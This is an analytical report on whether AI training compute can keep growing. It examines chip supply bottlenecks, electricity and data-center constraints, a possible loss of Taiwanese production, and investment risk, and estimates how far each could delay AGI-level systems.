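Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to run out. Epoch AI found that training time for leading models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. But if a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and the trend would reach that limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Companies may have stopped well short of that limit,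 since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that runs had settled at about two months. If training compute would otherwise grow 4x a year, it would grow only 2.9x a year without longer runs, unless companies add chips faster.

Chips should keep improving for years. Since 2023, computing power per dollar has risen 49% a year, mostly in jumps when a new generation goes on sale. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that hardware could improve at least another fiftyfold, which would take about a decade at recent rates.

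That leaves the number of chips, which forecasters count in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would give the same computing power. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it was running. If one company could eventually use a quarter of all chips for one run, its training compute could grow tenfold without any increase in the world's stock. But if the stock grows 2.5x a year and runs stop getting longer, training compute that grows 4x to 5x a year would need a quarter of the world's chips after three to five years.

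At about the same time, the leading companies could run out of room to increase their share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with 20% and those rates continue, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Training also competes for chips with running the models for customers, and Epoch AI finds that demand for running them is growing faster than supply.

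Growth in AI computing power has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock grew about 3.3x a year from 2022 to early 2026, but its *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. The amount of new capacity added grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

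### The supply chain

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer. A chip plant prints circuits on it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished processors then need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory with connections much denser than in an ordinary chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of the packaging.

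| Part of the chain | Capacity | Growth | Time to expand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | about 70 made a year | to 80–100 a year by 2030 | 12–18 months to deliver a machine |
| Leading-edge wafers | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | about 15% a year | 2 years to upgrade a plant, 4–5 to build one |
| Advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 2.6x in 2024, 1.9x in 2025 | perhaps 1–2 years |
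| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion market in 2025 | 1.9x in 2025 | perhaps 2 years |

The capacity figures for wafers, packaging and memory come from Epoch AI. The expansion times for packaging and memory are guesses based on how fast packaging grew and how long other chip plants take to upgrade.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and the shortage eased. Memory has been the bottleneck since. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD bought nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The three suppliers of this memory have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for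 the EUV machines those lines need.

Wafers have been easier to get, because AI chips used only about 12% of the leading-edge supply in 2025 and AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. That share could grow roughly eightfold before AI chips used every leading-edge wafer. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that chip production would grow 1.65x a year through 2027, but only about 1.25x a year afterward because wafer supply is limited.

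EUV machines could be the last limit on chip supply, and the slowest to ease. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects them to become the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, according to LongPort's report on a March 2026 interview. According to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' notes on the interview, it takes about 3.5 machines to make one gigawatt (GW) of AI chips a year, measured by the electricity the chips need. The notes project that about 700 machines will be in use by 2030, enough for 200 GW a year if they made nothing else.

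Chipmakers will also use these EUV machines to make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Energy analysts at Enverus estimate that AI used 20% to 25% of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. By Patel's arithmetic, that 30% would be 60 GW a year. ASML may also expand production faster than Patel assumes. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, from the newsletter Capital Regime Intelligence, reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. That would bring production to roughly 90 a year, well ahead of Patel's path to 100 in 2030.

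### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI has published two studies of whether training compute can keep growing until 2030. In 2024 it concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming runs of two to nine months. Chip supply would allow 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP, with a central estimate of 9 × 10^29. Electricity for a network of US data centers would allow 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30, and training data would allow 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32. Latency, the minimum time that signals take to pass through a model at each training step, would cap runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit and chips the second.

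*AI in 2030*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, came to a similar conclusion. If existing trends continued, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI found no compelling reason for growth to stop before then, though it named investment as the largest uncertainty.

Both forecasts look sound so far. The largest training run with a public estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 3x a year from there would just reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Three months of training there, at a typical 40% of the chips' top speed, would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is ten times as much as Grok 4 used, and about what growth of 4x to 5x a year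 would produce by the end of 2026.

Chip supply is ahead of the forecasts. *AI in 2030* projected a world stock of 600 million H100 equivalents by 2030, which requires the stock to double each year from the end of 2025. It has been growing 2.6x a year. Dean forecast 18 million for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026, but the stock reached about 20 million at the end of 2025 and is likely to be around 50 million a year later. These figures indicate what companies could train, but what they have actually trained is less certain because Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' training runs after early 2025.

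### Lead times

In a September 2025 article for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho made the best-known argument for expecting a slowdown. Investors could in theory pay for a thousand times as much compute at once, but they don't know how much a better AI would earn. They are more likely to pay for ten times as much, wait for the resulting AI to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last because larger orders need things that nobody has built yet.

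| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

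Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would move this to around 2035. The five-year delay depends heavily on how the waits accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding a single year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years.

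Edelman and Ho also give several reasons why the effect might be smaller. Companies could keep increasing their training compute 5x a year for another year or two by using more of their chips for training. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks without waiting for sales. Companies can also shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have the money and by building faster, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Each tenfold step might add only four months. They still think a slowdown is likely.

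The build-out of 2026 mostly contradicts the data center part of this argument. OpenAI's spending on compute, which Edelman and Ho used to estimate the 2.2x, has been growing 3x a year, and Anthropic's 4x. Gigawatt data centers take about 2.1 years to build, at the short end of the range in the table. Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion site as a slow project that would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Investors have also seen returns quickly, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

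The part about chip plants has held up better. Memory makers have more orders than they can fill, and they can't get a new plant before 2028, however much they spend. Growth at the largest sites may be slowing too. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion by January 2028 would mean a doubling time of about 11 months.

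### How far growth could fall by 2031

Several forecasters expect the growth of the world's compute stock to slow steadily until about 2031. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, annual growth falls from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV machines is limited. World capacity would still grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW, and half of all EUV capacity would be enough to make the chips for it. The forecast builds on work by the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 expected 435 GW by 2030. An earlier Europe 2031 draft gives the AI Futures Project's newer figure as 300 GW.

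The 1.25x growth rate is for gigawatts, and computing power would grow faster because chips do more computing per watt every year. AI chips became 1.28x as efficient each year from 2010 to 2024. If that continues, 1.25x growth in gigawatts means about 1.6x growth in computing power. Dean's forecast for the years after 2027 implies nearly the same rate, with 1.25x from making more chips and 1.35x from making better ones. The two forecasts share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weak evidence. Some of the apparent fall from 3.4x may come from a change of units, because 3.4x is very close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.3x for growth in computing power.

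Enverus is more pessimistic and expects AI chip production of 25 GW a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Even if production were 25 GW in every year from 2026, world capacity would reach only about 155 GW by the end of 2030, half the AI Futures Project's figure. The forecast seems too low, because the chips added in 2026 probably need around 20 GW already, counting cooling and other equipment, and production would have to almost stop growing. Enverus may be counting only the electricity that the chips themselves use.

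Compute keeps growing in all of these forecasts. According to Epoch AI, once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, keeping up 4x growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. But even if spending stayed constant, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

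### Losing Taiwan's chip plants

A war or blockade that stopped chip production in Taiwan would do much more damage in the short run. TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge wafers, mostly in Taiwan. It makes the processors for AI chips about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship and packages them about 8 weeks before, so chips at either stage would be stuck and deliveries would nearly stop within about two months. Memory makers in South Korea could keep working, but there would be few processors to attach their memory to.

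If chip production in Taiwan stopped, every chip outside Taiwan would still work. The number in operation would rise for a while, because companies take three to six months to install the chips they buy. At the end of 2025, probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold were running, so installing the rest would have increased the working stock by between a quarter and two-thirds. AI companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. A stoppage would therefore be much less harmful than losing nine-tenths of existing compute.

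Replacing Taiwan's output would probably take about four to five years, the time Edelman and Ho's table gives for building any new leading-edge plant. Construction takes about three of those years, judging by TSMC's Arizona plant, and permits and preparation take most of the rest. A shortage of EUV machines could add to the delay. If there will be 700 of them by 2030 and ASML makes 70 to 100 a year, fewer than 300 were in use at the end of 2025. Replacing 150 would take ASML's entire output for about two years.

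Some supply could return sooner. Other manufacturers make about 10% of leading-edge wafers, and AI chips used only 12% in 2025. If governments reserved all the surviving capacity for AI, there would be nearly as many wafers for AI chips as in 2025. But Nvidia and others would first have to redesign their chips for another company's process, and the industry would need new packaging lines. Demand has also grown a lot since 2025. Plausibly, almost no new AI chips would be made for two years, then production would partly recover, returning to full output only after four or five years.

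### The delay in the reference case

In one scenario, training compute keeps growing 4x a year through 2027, while leading companies increase their share of the world's chips. Growth then falls to 3x in 2028, 2.5x in 2029, 2x in 2030 and 1.6x a year from 2031. In the other, the loss of Taiwan stops training compute from growing for four and a half years from the start of 2027, after which it grows 4x a year again. The delays below are again simple arithmetic, not published forecasts. The last column assumes that software progress depends partly on compute and slows only after a lag.

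| | Delay if software continues at 3x a year | Delay if software slows in proportion | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual slowdown | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Loss of Taiwanese production | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Using the best guesses, an AGI-level system would arrive in mid-2033 with a gradual slowdown and in mid-2034 after a loss of Taiwanese production. The longest delays in the table would move it to autumn 2035 and the start of 2036, both before the late 2030s. The Taiwan estimate leaves out the wider effects of a war on the economy and on AI companies.

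The gradual slowdown would add less than two years to forecasts that already include slower chip growth, such as the AI Futures Project's. It would barely delay the group's November 2026 dates, which fall near the start of 2028, because most of the slowdown comes after that.

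## Electricity and sites for data centers

In the United States, the electricity and buildings that AI chips need can take longer to arrange than the chips. A power shortage could therefore slow compute growth even if chipmakers delivered every order on time.

### From power to compute

The compute in a training run equals the power it draws, times the hardware's efficiency in operations per second per watt, times the length of the run. Growth in compute is therefore growth in power times growth in efficiency, with longer runs adding a little.

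The power needed for the largest training runs grew 2.2x a year from 2018 to 2025, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) prepared with Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips perform 40% more operations per watt each year, and training runs became 26% to 50% longer each year. If run length also grew 40% a year, training compute would grow 4.3x a year (2.2 × 1.4 × 1.4), close to the 4.2x that EPRI reports.

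According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. Those rates are 2.3x and 3.3x a year, so computing power per watt must have risen about 43% a year.

Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will depend more on growth in power. If chips kept getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, power would then have to grow 2.9x a year for training compute to grow 4x.

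If usable power grew only 20% a year, compute would grow 1.2 × 1.4, or about 1.7x a year. Even if runs also became 20% longer each year, the top of EPRI's range, compute would grow only 2x a year. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, compute could grow no faster than power. Using an energy model of the US economy, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* that long-run electricity demand depends heavily on how long the efficiency gains last.

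The 20% figure has some historical basis. Total North American data center capacity grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and Virginia's utilities were planning for 10% to 17%. AI capacity grew much faster by taking a larger share of the total, which was easy when that share was only about 8%. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that 15% overall growth would still let AI capacity grow 47% a year until 2030. Once AI uses most of the capacity, it can't grow much faster than the total.

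### Estimates for 2030 and the sites of 2026

| What Epoch AI estimated for 2030 | Power in GW | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply at a single US site | 1–5 | Utilities' plans and proposed campuses |
| Supply for one run spread across the US | 2–45 | One company's share of forecast US capacity |
| Demand of the largest training run (with EPRI) | 4–16 | Trends in compute, efficiency and run length |
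| Demand of the leading supercomputer | 9 | Power keeps doubling every year |

The estimate for a training run spread across multiple sites starts from about 40 GW of US data center capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, that becomes 90 GW by 2030. Other uses take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. If the largest company has a third of that and puts 80% of its share into one run, the run can use 8 GW. The range is wide because Epoch AI was unsure of both the growth rates and the starting capacity.

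In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need roughly 6 GW of power. That run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 MW. Power would rise only about 200-fold because Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The 6 GW is slightly more than one site was expected to supply but less than the 8 GW available to a run spread across several sites.

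The 4 to 16 GW range is a forecast of demand, and EPRI and Epoch AI did not model whether the grid could supply it. The low end is based on the 2.2x trend continuing, and the high end is based on companies adding more chips instead of lengthening their runs. The 9 GW figure is a simpler extrapolation from Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers.

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest site by power in November 2026, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling, which adds perhaps 20% to 40%. Companies have already reached the bottom of the 1 to 5 GW range for 2030.

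The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. From New Carlisle to Fairwater, power at the largest site would double about every 16 months instead of every ten. Part of that slowdown may not be real, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a bigger one for 2028 could still break ground. Even at the slower rate of 1.7x a year, the largest site at the end of 2030 would have almost 9 GW. OpenAI's Stargate sites, of which Abilene is the first, should together exceed 9 GW by 2029.

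Supplying enough power nationally may be harder than supplying any one site. EPRI expected AI capacity in the US to rise from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030. The starting figure now looks too low, because Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, of which the US would have 15 GW under EPRI's assumption of a 50% share. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 100 GW for the US by 2030 if growth continues, compared with the average of 120 GW that all of US industry used in 2025.

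### Obstacles and ways round them

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it. Before a grid operator connects a large new user or power plant, it simulates the effect at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. Operators mostly process requests in the order they arrive. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

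Speculative requests make the wait longer. A developer can ask to connect the same project in several places and keep only the best. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and after a withdrawal the grid operator may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue. By October 2025 developers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Most of these data centers will probably never be built.

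Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own power. xAI's first Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. This approach is getting harder. Waits for large transformers have grown from months to years, and gas turbines are even scarcer, according to *The Great Power Up*, an overview by the law firm Foley & Lardner. A gigawatt of gas generation also needs a large pipeline, and in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI site with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Private power projects can also fail for commercial reasons. Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, lost a third of its market value in one day when a prospective tenant ended a $150 million funding deal, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*.

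Flexible demand could free far more power. Utilities build grids for a few hours of peak demand a year, and much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. If data centers agreed to shut down for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year, existing US grids would have room for another 76 GW of data centers. They would give up only 0.25% of their annual energy use and roughly the same share of their computing. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already do this if it were easy. Training runs need steady power, and a grid operator has to trust that the data center will switch off when asked.

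A company that can't find several gigawatts in one place can divide a training run among sites. Epoch AI modeled a 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern US, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Every site would process part of each batch of training data, then exchange its results with the others before the next batch. Processing a batch would take about five seconds and the exchange less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The 4,800 km dedicated fiber network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

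Nvidia has already tested training across two data centers 1,000 km apart. A network of 23 sites would have more points of failure and would need permits in many states, so Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than about 10 GW. Splitting a training run across sites also does not increase the total supply of power.

Some construction is moving abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates should have 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, more than half as many as Meta's Hyperion. Sites in Malaysia and Portugal should each have nearly half a million by late 2027. But Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. China has plenty of electricity. After touring its AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma said people there treated power as a "solved problem"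 (Fortune, 2025). But China is short of chips, and Huawei's Horinger data center has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five others banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community will now require a vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Only Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry, by rejecting extra reviews for industrial projects.

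Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land. The evidence on bills is mixed. States with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. Pollution from on-site power is easier to demonstrate. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines, so a company that generates its own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection may provoke more opposition.

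So far, local refusals have probably moved data centers more than they have reduced the total, because the industry needs few locations. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a few dozen willing communities could host most of the capacity planned for 2030. A refused project is still delayed, possibly by years if it loses its place in the grid queue.

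State governments could delay construction more than local governments can. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. The incoming governor of Texas urged her predecessor to impose one until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. A long pause in Texas would matter more than all 41 local measures, because so many of the largest projects are there. If several big states acted together, or Congress adopted a national moratorium, companies could not replace all the lost sites quickly.

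### A binding limit or a modest cost

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing power. Many people in the industry agree. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects power to limit every future data center.

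The opposing argument is that power is cheap compared with the data center it supplies. A gas plant for a 1 GW data center costs about $3.5 billion, and the building and chips cost about $30 billion, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. The plant adds around 12% to the cost. Epoch AI's 2024 study put power infrastructure higher, at 40% of the cost of the chips by 2030. On Asterisk's figures, that would be $8 billion, or about 27% extra. A company prepared to spend $30 billion would probably pay either amount to avoid leaving its chips idle.

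Both views can be right, because they concern different periods. Money can't produce a turbine or a transmission line next month, but it can buy a lot of generation within the three to five years that Epoch AI thinks a major expansion would take. The events of 2026 favor the view that money can solve the power problem. Power at the largest site kept doubling every ten months despite 55-month queues, and memory chips were sold out, which suggests that buyers expected to have the electricity to run them.

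Power and sites for data centers look harder to secure after 2028. Companies will have used up many of the easiest sites, and the operator of the main Texas grid forecasts a power shortage in summer 2028. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity to meet projected demand, although the cost of its auction had risen from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. Supply is responding, though. Solar power is on course to meet most of the growth in US demand for the first time, and utilities are closing coal plants at the slowest pace since 2010, according to Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap*.

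### The delay in the reference case

The table gives the delay in years for two power shortages, again by simple arithmetic on the reference case. In the milder shortage, power for the largest training runs grows 1.7x a year from the start of 2027, the rate implied by the increase from New Carlisle to Fairwater. In the severe shortage, power keeps up with demand through 2027 and then grows only 20% a year. In both cases, operations per watt improve 40% a year and training runs stay the same length, so training compute grows 2.4x a year in the milder case and 1.7x in the severe one.

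| Growth in power | Delay if software continues at 3x a year | Delay if software slows in proportion | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7x a year from the start of 2027 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.2x a year from the start of 2028 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 3 |

The best guesses for when an AGI-level system will arrive are early 2033 and mid-2034. Only the severe shortage could delay it into the late 2030s, to mid-2037, and only if software progress slowed in full proportion to compute.

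A shortage that severe seems unlikely. If the world had 100 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2027, 20% growth would add 20 GW in 2028, about as much as in 2026, and then only slightly more each year. Utilities, turbine makers and foreign governments would all have to fail to expand while customers were offering to pay extra. Even the milder case assumes that companies don't divide their training runs among sites. A delay of about one year from electricity is therefore more likely than either best guess.

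Much of that year would overlap with the delay from chips. If chip production slows as much as some forecasters expect, AI's demand for power will by 2031 grow almost as slowly as supply does in the severe case. Electricity would cause extra delay only if it ran short before chips did.

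## A fall in investment

Compute keeps growing only while somebody pays for it. The cost has nearly doubled in a year, and investors could refuse to fund the next increase long before chipmakers or utilities reach their limits.

### Who pays

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft provide most of the money. In February 2026 they forecast capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The forecast later rose to $745 billion, on top of $1.1 trillion since 2023, according to Financial Times figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Goldman Sachs puts the biggest spenders' total at $405 billion for 2025 and projects almost $1.2 trillion for 2027, according to SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden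 AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* (2026).

These sums now exceed the companies' own earnings. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Its capital spending had more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion. That was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling bonds, and had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, though it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

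The companies have promised to spend far more. By Bloomberg's count, the four and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion for future leases, some lasting 30 years. Part of this money is not for data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). According to a Morgan Stanley analysis, developers and suppliers can borrow against such promises and start building before the technology companies have paid anything (Axios, 2026, *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*). Smaller companies that rely on a few large customers therefore owe much of the debt behind the build-out.

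OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power and pay for it with revenue and money from investors. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. These funds could cover the next year's commitments three times over, but Anthropic will need much more revenue to meet the remaining $825 billion.

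How quickly a loss of funding would affect the number of chips depends on who loses it. If nobody would lend to Alphabet or buy its shares, it could still invest the roughly $42 billion a quarter that its operations bring in. That is 17% less than it invested in the third quarter but, over a year, little more than half of the $300 billion it plans to invest in 2027. A data center developer that lost its lenders might have to stop building at once. An AI company with disappointing sales would order less computing power. The analyst Gene Munster told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's compute contracts depend on its growth rate.

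Chips already installed would keep working in all these cases. If OpenAI failed, other companies could rent its data centers, probably at a lower price. Chips and buildings already on order would mostly still arrive, although Axios points out that buyers could try to renegotiate. Todd thinks the effects of a spending cut might take a couple of years to appear, because past investment has already paid for much of the coming growth.

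### Whether a crash is likely

OpenAI's finances are the best evidence for the pessimists. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Gizmodo, and then by about 50% in the third. But *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter and was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. Yet OpenAI has reportedly committed about $600 billion to future compute, which Fortune says makes sense only if its revenue roughly doubles every year.

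The whole industry needs similar growth. Bain consultants estimate that AI must bring in $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the data centers, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's latest figure add up to about $118 billion a year, which would have to double every year for four years to reach $2 trillion. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the starting point is higher, but the required growth is still very fast for businesses of this size.

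Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) cites the Bank of England's warning of a "sharp correction" in technology shares and an IMF comparison with the dot-com boom. It also argues that language models have stopped improving much, which the progress of 2026 has contradicted. The financial warnings don't depend on that claim, because a company can borrow too much even when it is building something useful.

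Anthropic's results are the best evidence on the other side. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but that is still equivalent to 4.7x a year. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to Nolan, the company attributed this mainly to the high price of computing power bought on short contracts, and it also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Since Anthropic is paying extra for compute at short notice, it probably has more customers than it can serve.

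Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and the cloud business's profit margin rose to 36.2%. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, partly because search grew less than analysts expected. The analyst Luke Lango called the difficulty a "how do we pay for it" problem, since customers clearly want the product.

A slowdown in spending growth seems more likely than a collapse. In its *2027 economic outlook* (2026), Oxford Economics also expects slower growth in AI investment and more volatile share prices, because of AI companies' large liabilities and competition from China. It thinks a major downturn would need a trigger. But several companies now need outside money to fund their plans, so a fall in share prices could reduce construction more than it would have in 2024.

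### Earlier busts

Investors have overspent on useful technologies before. After Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, spending on new lines fell for several years, but the network kept growing. The American technology bust of 2001 is a closer comparison, and the statistics for it are better. The economist Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, gives these yearly percentage changes in US business investment:

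| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All information technology, in dollars | +16.0 | −16.6 | +0.2 | +15.5 |
| Communications equipment, in dollars | +28.6 | −21.1 | −9.8 | +15.2 |
| Computers, in dollars | +9.2 | −23.4 | +8.4 | +25.4 |
| Computers, adjusted for prices | +22.9 | −3.5 | +22.9 | +39.6 |

The bust was much milder for computers in real terms than in dollars because prices were falling. Businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but computers became about 21% cheaper, so businesses bought almost as many as before. By the end of 2003, they were spending slightly more than in 2000 and buying two-thirds more computing equipment. Real investment was also growing slightly faster than its late-1990s average of 36% a year, though businesses never made up for the purchases they had skipped.

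Telecommunications suffered more. Capital spending by US local telephone companies fell by about 50% from its peak in 2000, according to the Economic Policy Institute. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* attributes the earlier surge to communications companies' overly optimistic profit expectations. People in the industry had claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, or growing about 17x a year. The Richmond Fed, a branch of the US central bank, put the real growth at about 100% a year. The carriers ran out of money because they had built for demand that did not exist yet. The technology had not stalled, since traffic was still doubling annually.

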